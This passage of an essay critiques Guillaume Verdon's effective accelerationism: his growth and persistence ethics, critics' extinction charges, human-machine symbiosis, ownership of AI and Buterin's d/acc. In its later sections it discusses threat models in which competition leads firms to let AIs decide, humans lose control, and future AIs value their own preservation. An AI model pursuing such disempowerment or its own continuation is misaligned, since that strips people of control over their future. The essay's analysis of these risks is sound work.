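This is plausible for software, since a company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but bodies are harder to repair. Scientists designed Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, yet almost a year passed before regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first for general use, and by then more than a million people had died. A better AI might shorten testing and manufacturing. Even so, whether defence keeps up will vary by technology and can't be predicted from a general law of growing intelligence.

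### What Leahy wanted, and the quarrel afterwards

For much of the debate, Leahy asked the questions and Verdon had to defend himself. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* complains that, two hours in, Leahy had still not given a coherent account of his own view of AI risk. Verdon later accused Leahy of grandstanding. Because the questioning was so one-sided, the debate was more useful as a test of e/acc than as a comparison of the two men's programmes.

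The conversation turned to what Leahy would do, then to institutions and regulation, which took up more than half an hour. He argued that a society must limit competition. People can compete for money and status but may not kill their rivals to win, and the state enforces that limit, ultimately by force. Machine Learning Street Talk summarises Verdon's side as a warning about too much legislation and central control.

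That argument led Verdon to claim online after the debate that Leahy had called for violence. On the evidence, the accusation was unfair. In context, Leahy was describing how laws work, and a government also relies on force when it arrests burglars. The critic who took timestamped notes thought Leahy's wording was a tactical mistake but not a threat, and observed that Verdon had raised no serious objection at the time.

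Verdon could have made the better point that a worldwide ban on advanced AI would need enforcement against people who refuse to comply, and that its supporters should say how far they would go. Hsu raised this on Manifold by citing the novel *Dune*, in which anyone who builds a thinking machine faces death. When Hsu asked if people who fear AI want such a world, Verdon answered, "practically, yeah". That may be true of a few of them, but a government can restrict a technology without executing hobbyists, as most governments do with explosives.

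### Two civilisations with the same score

Two imaginary civilisations illustrate the trouble with using growth as a measure of good. Each uses ten thousand trillion watts, which scores exactly 1 on the Kardashev scale. In the first, ten billion people have a million watts each, about four hundred times today's average, and use it to live as they like. In the second, there are no people. Automated factories use the power to build more automated factories, and nothing in them feels anything.

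The two worlds have the same Kardashev score. If the factories used 1% more power, their world would score slightly higher, at about 1.0004, and anyone who measured goodness by that score would have to call it the better world.

On Manifold, Hsu asked Verdon about capturing half the Sun's energy and pointed out that this was "quite a different goal" from the happiness of apes, meaning humans. Verdon accepted the contrast but added that we don't have to leave our brains behind.

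He could defend the score as a rough guide, saying that it measures something that usually goes along with a good life. For most of history, people with more energy have been warmer, better fed and able to travel further. He could add that a world of unhappy or absent people would stagnate and lose in the end. But energy use went along with human welfare because humans did the work and made the decisions. If machines could run an economy without us, the connection might break, which is the future that worries his critics.

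Verdon sometimes uses a different measure. He told Manifold that a civilisation's intelligence is its power multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and he called this intelligence "the ultimate good". Unlike the Kardashev scale, this measure accounts for efficiency, but it doesn't distinguish between the two imaginary worlds if the factories are as intelligent as the people.

### Pain as a bad estimate

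Verdon responds most fully to objections of this kind by attacking the usual alternative, hedonic utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most pleasure and the least suffering. He associates it with effective altruism, though he told Manifold he wasn't sure that everyone in that movement holds it. He begins by arguing that pleasure and pain are the brain's running estimate of whether our chances of persisting are going up or down. Pain warns us that we may be in danger of dying. A break-up hurts, he suggested, because it makes us less likely to pass on our genes or our ideas.

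Pleasure is an estimate of persistence, but it is often wrong. Slot machines, drugs and endless feeds of short videos feel good without helping anyone persist. A civilisation that set out to maximise pleasure might end with everyone drugged and wearing a headset. Verdon concludes that we should stop relying on this noisy and biased estimate and maximise persistence directly, using a measure taken from physics.

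Much of this is reasonable. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, which is good evidence that pain protects us. The drugged civilisation is also a problem for hedonic utilitarians. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar objection in 1974 with an imaginary machine that could give people any experience they liked. Most people say they wouldn't plug in for life, so they must care about something besides how life feels.

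The last step is weak. Verdon assumes that because pain evolved to warn us about threats to survival, threats to survival are what make pain bad. But if an operation will succeed with or without an anaesthetic, and the pain would do no lasting harm, the patient will live just as long either way. If persistence were all that mattered, the anaesthetic would be worthless, which nobody facing surgery would accept. Similarly, sex presumably feels good because it leads to children, but a couple using contraception aren't mistaken to value the pleasure.

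Rejecting hedonic utilitarianism doesn't commit someone to valuing persistence instead. Nozick's readers could conclude that friendship, knowledge and real achievement matter as well as pleasure. Leahy didn't argue as a hedonic utilitarian in the 2024 debate, so refuting that view doesn't answer his objections.

Verdon would also have to say what is supposed to persist. A virus and its patient both keep themselves going, and physics gives no reason to favour the patient. Verdon acknowledges that genes, tribes and ideas all compete to last, and says that he tries to be impartial and to extend the life of civilisation as a whole. But he chose that aim, and another physicist with the same equations could choose the survival of the human species, or of one family.

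Verdon compares critics who want a more human-centred ethics to people shouting at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. Galileo was correcting a factual mistake about where the Earth is. People who care most about other people needn't be making such a mistake, just as most parents who put their own children first don't believe those children are at the centre of the universe.

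Verdon himself doesn't seem to put persistence first. On Manifold he described a future in which a world government uses a single powerful AI to manufacture public consent to everything it does. He predicted that such a society would stagnate and eventually die out, which gives him a reason to oppose it on grounds of persistence. But he also said that it would be "no way to live", and that he would rather die than let it happen. Presumably he would feel the same about a tyranny that lasted a million years. If so, he values freedom for its own sake, as many of his critics do.

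## What place the argument leaves for humans

Verdon's critics rest much of their case on one bullet point in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where he and bayeslord disclaim any particular allegiance to the biological substrate. Verdon and bayeslord wrote the line to set e/acc apart from transhumanism. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people longer lives, sharper minds and sturdier bodies, so people remain part of the future, though they might look very unlike today's humans. Verdon's posthumanism doesn't require that. If intelligence spreads through the galaxy on silicon, he seems to count it as a success whether or not the minds involved began as human ones.

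Verdon's main reason is that most free energy lies far from Earth, and he and bayeslord think consciousness must be "transduced" to non-biological materials to reach it. They call working on this directly one of the best ways to help civilisation grow.

The word "transduced" is ambiguous. A microphone is a transducer because it turns sound into an electrical signal while keeping the content. In that sense, Verdon would be moving existing minds onto machines, perhaps by copying brains, and many transhumanists would be happy to survive that way. But training a new mind from scratch in a data centre would also put consciousness on silicon, without transferring any person. He and bayeslord don't specify in the notes which they had in mind. In either case, the argument shows at most that machines must do the travelling, so people can stay on Earth as they are, as they have while robots explored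 Mars.

Verdon and bayeslord also call it "awfully anthropocentric" in the notes to treat transhumanism as the only moral path, and predict that people will one day see that view as we now see geocentrism. They add that if each of our ancestor species had feared its own offshoots, we would not exist.

That is true, but it is the winners' view of evolution. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees is gone, and every other species of great ape is now at risk of extinction, largely because of us. We can be glad that our branch appeared, but an ape who could have foreseen all this would have had good reason to object. People deciding whether to welcome superhuman AI are in that ape's position.

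### What the critics allege

Palladium inferred its charge that e/acc aims at human extinction from what supporters say they want. They want artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) as soon as possible, with nobody in control of the process. The writer believed that real AGI would replace humanity, and concluded that replacement was the aim. But people don't aim at every consequence that somebody else predicts. Verdon doesn't expect AGI to wipe people out, so this argument could show at most that he backs policies that endanger them.

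Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, compared e/acc with effective altruism in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* in December 2023. Torres imagined a map on which the two movements are so close that they merge when seen from five steps back. Researchers who study harms that AI already does, such as worker exploitation, biased algorithms and disinformation, are about three feet away. Torres thought the main difference between the two movements was that accelerationists consider the existential risk from AGI very low or zero. This comparison, too, is mostly about endangering people through overconfidence about the future and neglect of the present, and it doesn't depend on anyone wanting humans gone.

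The harshest accusation came from a blogger who reviewed the dispute a few days after Forbes identified Verdon. He was confident that Verdon expects the actions he backs to kill everyone and thinks this would be good. He added that perhaps 15% of people who use the e/acc label agree with Verdon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill us all, had a similar impression. He doubted that he and Verdon had much to debate, because they seemed to agree about what would happen and disagree only about whether it was terrible.

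Verdon's statements under his own name don't support this. Later that month he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the world is too chaotic for anyone to calculate the probability of doom, and that he expected the market to favour AIs that do what people want. If he believes this, he isn't knowingly working towards extinction, though he may be badly wrong.

One reader of the blogger's survey, who belonged to neither camp, defended Verdon differently. He recalled Verdon saying that AI wouldn't murder everyone because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. But if lost consciousness is all that makes extinction bad, enough new machine minds could make up for it. The same reader thought that if an asteroid killed every human, e/acc supporters would call it good that AI survived. Many people might agree, since something is better than nothing, but they would still think a great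 deal had been lost. Whether Verdon would think so too is the hardest thing to establish about him.

### Verdon's answers in 2023 and 2024

Fridman asked Verdon whether he worried that AI would replace humans. Verdon said people would most likely augment themselves with AI, as they have begun to do with phones. AI not tied to biology would exist alongside them, and the two would trade, much as companies do. He conceded that humans might become a smaller share of the workforce, with AIs doing many of the jobs, but he expected far more prosperity. He said people who refused all this could go back to the forest.

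He also appealed to a duty to future humans, because a larger civilisation could support more of them. Many effective altruists give the same reason for preventing extinction. Fridman then read out the goals from an earlier e/acc newsletter post, which include spreading humanity beyond the Earth and promoting human flourishing through policies that favour population and economic growth. These statements are evidence that Verdon doesn't want humans gone and, somewhat less strongly, that he isn't indifferent to their survival.

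But Verdon told Fridman in the same answer that civilisation will converge on whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest. His optimism about people therefore depends on a forecast that people working with AI will keep growing faster than AI alone. If they don't, his principle favours AI alone. In chess, teams of humans and computers could still outplay computers for some years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the programs eventually became so strong that a human partner added almost nothing.

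Over the following year, Verdon increasingly presented his case as a defence of people against those who would control AI. In February, in the Bankless podcast episode *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024), he argued that those who fear AI are taking humanity in the worst possible direction. That December, in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he discussed how to keep AGI beyond the control of any single corporation or government. The magazine's introduction also quoted him, as Beff Jezos, telling rivals that they were building an artificial god in the human image while e/acc was building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us". Verdon had told Fridman that the god talk was partly a game, so the quotation is weak evidence of his views.

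Marc Andreessen described technology and markets as "pro-human" in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. Verdon did not use the word in either of his long interviews, in 2023 and 2026. He told Fridman that e/acc and effective altruism both try to "ensure humanity flourishes" but disagree about how to measure flourishing.

### When nothing could compensate

In the Manifold interview published in July 2026, Steve Hsu asked about someone who accepts that the universe tends towards greater intelligence but is attached to being an ape. This person would say that nothing could compensate them if humans went away.

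Verdon said he understood the wish to see our genes and ideas last. Evolution gave it to us, he said, and we wouldn't be here if our ancestors had lacked it. But he thought people should step outside the competition between genes and ideas and look at it as a whole. In his view, everyone in it is made of the same lifelike matter, which is rare and "extremely precious". He wanted a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of, partly because he expected people to argue seriously soon about whether machines are conscious.

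Verdon's appeal to evolution doesn't show that the attachment is a mistake. Evolution also gave us our love for our children and, in Verdon's account, the wish to persist on which he builds his ethics. Impartiality doesn't support his conclusion either. An observer who gave a human and an equally conscious machine the same weight would still count the end of eight billion people as an enormous loss. But that observer couldn't say that *nothing* could compensate for it, and on this point Verdon really does disagree with Hsu's imaginary objector.

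When Hsu raised the point again, Verdon added that nobody can preserve humanity as it is, because our genes would drift even if we shut down every machine. He is right over long enough periods, but having distant descendants who don't look like us is different from having none.

### The paths he foresees

Verdon described several futures to Hsu. Humans could stay as they are, in which case he expects them to become less fit and die out. They could change their biology quickly, perhaps with AI to guide the changes. They could merge with machines through wearable devices or implants. There would also be wholly synthetic minds with no tie to humans, perhaps running on computers in orbit around the Sun. He thinks all of this will happen and that nobody can stop it, and he said he was "at peace with all these paths happening".

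In context, the remark is milder than it sounds. Verdon was describing many kinds of mind existing at once, and he immediately went on to argue against needless suffering and oppression. Still, one of the paths ends with unmodified humans dying out, and he didn't say that he would regret it. He is similarly calm about his own death. He told Fridman that he wasn't afraid of death and thought it useful because it makes room for new people and ideas, and he told Hsu's colleagues that he would happily upload his mind but doesn't need to live forever. Many people admire that attitude to one's own death, but it is harder to admire when it is applied to others who haven't agreed to it.

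His prediction about people who stay the same is also less certain than he suggests. Hsu joked that they could join the Amish, who reject much modern technology. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, more than twice as many as in 2000, while women in high-tech South Korea average fewer than one child. But the Amish flourish in a country that protects them by law and doesn't make them serve in its army. Unmodified humans might last a long time among much more capable minds if those minds treated them as well as the United States treats the Amish. Whether they would is a political question that evolutionary fitness doesn't settle.

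Verdon hopes for a symbiosis in which people and machines help each other. He wants to align machines with human interests and to make human culture friendlier to machines' survival. He thinks that today's AIs have little interest in preserving themselves but future ones may have more, and that people who talk about bombing data centres risk starting the war they fear.

A symbiosis lasts only while each partner offers something that the other can't get more easily elsewhere. Verdon told Hsu that biology is "totally underexplored". A brain runs on about 20 watts, and he guessed that a leading AI model might need a megawatt, or 50,000 times as much. He suggested that AI could help redesign our genes for higher intelligence and longer lives. It could also adapt people to Mars, so that settlers wouldn't have to adapt by natural selection, a process in which most of them would suffer and die.

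This is the most hopeful part of his account for anyone who values the human body, but his own work undermines it. If Extropic achieved the 10,000-fold energy saving it hopes for on some AI workloads, his megawatt would fall to 100 watts, about what a resting human body uses. The comparison is rough, since one cluster serves many people at once and the company expects much smaller savings for models like today's chatbots. But Verdon himself expects machines to match human energy efficiency, or come closer to it, within a decade, and people would then need to offer something besides thinking that uses little energy.

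### Who owns the machines

Verdon's best argument on behalf of people doesn't depend on thermodynamics. He argues that if one company or government has far better AI than everyone else, it can predict what the rest will do, manipulate them and rule them. Well-meaning founders don't solve this, because centralized power attracts people who want to seize it. Verdon therefore wants many parties to have AI of roughly similar strength. He supports open-source models and wants everybody to own a personal AI that only they control. On Manifold, he proposed a right to computing power equivalent to the US Second Amendment right to bear arms.

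He has made this argument consistently. In 2023 he told Fridman that concentrated AI power was one of the biggest existential risks, and that history gives much better evidence for this risk than *The Terminator* does for killer robots. The argument bears on the charge against him because it is about what would happen to people. Someone who cared only about total intelligence would have no special reason to object to a tyranny that was good at producing it.

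However, AIs could balance one another and still leave humans with little power. Fridman put to Verdon an objection from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection favours AIs over people and could lead to our extinction. Suppose a hundred companies have equally good AI. A firm that lets its AI make decisions without waiting for a person will often beat one that doesn't, so the others follow, and people gradually lose control without any AI conquering them. Something similar happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. Nobody plotted against them, and competition among car and tractor makers only sped up the decline.

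Verdon replied that the market selects for AIs that are useful to humans, because people pay to run the AIs that help them and drop the rest, much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs. This is a reasonable account of the present, when nearly all customers are human. It becomes less convincing if AIs do most of the buying as well as the work, because an AI could then prosper by being useful to other AIs.

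His proposal for personal ownership is a better answer. Horses owned nothing, but people who owned the machines could live well on the income from them, even if nobody needed their labour. However, ownership lasts only as long as courts and police uphold it, and they might come to depend on AI too. Ownership would also have to be widespread, or most people would still be in the horses' position.

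Verdon's neutrality about substrates makes this harder. On Manifold he said he wanted to extend freedom of speech to machines. If conscious machines deserve the same consideration as people, it is hard to see why they should have freedom of speech but not property rights. If they could own themselves and one another, wide ownership of AI would no longer guarantee anything to humans. Verdon could restrict property to people, but that would give some preference to the biological substrate, contrary to his neutrality.

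### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares Verdon's fear of concentrated power and his enthusiasm for technology. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands for "defensive", among other things. He argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that people should deliberately favour technologies that make it easier to protect themselves than to attack others, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and encryption. He also wanted people to keep real power over the future and not become the pets of superintelligent machines.

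Buterin starts from what is good for people and chooses technologies to suit, while Verdon starts from growth and expects people to benefit. The two approaches will usually agree about a vaccine. They diverge if the fastest way to grow is to leave humans out of the decisions. Buterin has a reason to resist that even if growth is slower as a result, but to resist it Verdon needs to show that leaving humans out would slow growth in the long run.

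Somebody has to decide which technologies count as defensive, and Verdon can object that officials choose badly and that power over the choice attracts the wrong people. This is a good objection to a world government with a list of permitted inventions, but a much weaker one to Buterin, since donors and companies can pay for air filters without banning anything else. Verdon himself brought up d/acc in the Fridman interview, and he didn't reject it. He called it a "fork" of e/acc that looks for a middle ground with AI safety, and said that the best point between centralisation and decentralisation is always somewhere in the middle.

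### A change of mind or of emphasis

In 2022 Verdon described the human form as a restriction on intelligence and urged people to work on moving beyond it. By 2026 he was talking about symbiosis, longer lives and better human brains. He may have changed his mind, or he may have softened his language for a wider audience.

Most of the evidence suggests that Verdon has changed his emphasis rather than his views about humanity. The 2022 notes already described life as a "very special state of matter" that people should maintain, and by 2023 he was predicting, as he still does, that augmented humans and synthetic minds would coexist. In 2026 he still compared human-centred ethics to geocentrism and expected minds with no human ancestry. He told Manifold that his views "have evolved", but he was talking about government. He used to want no centralisation and now accepts a little, such as a central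 bank that sets one interest rate. He also allowed that some regulation of AI might eventually be right, though he thinks none is best for now.

Verdon said that as Beff Jezos he deliberately took the position furthest from the prevailing one, even though his own opinions might lie somewhere in between. This makes it more likely that his interviews are closer to what he thinks than his Beff Jezos posts are. But he gave this explanation after the fact, and it is convenient for him as the head of a company.

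Verdon's interest in improving human biology seems to have grown. The notes barely mention it, while in 2026 he told people who believe in the biological substrate to "accelerate it". But this fits his original principle, because someone who doesn't particularly favor either biology or silicon can be enthusiastic about both.
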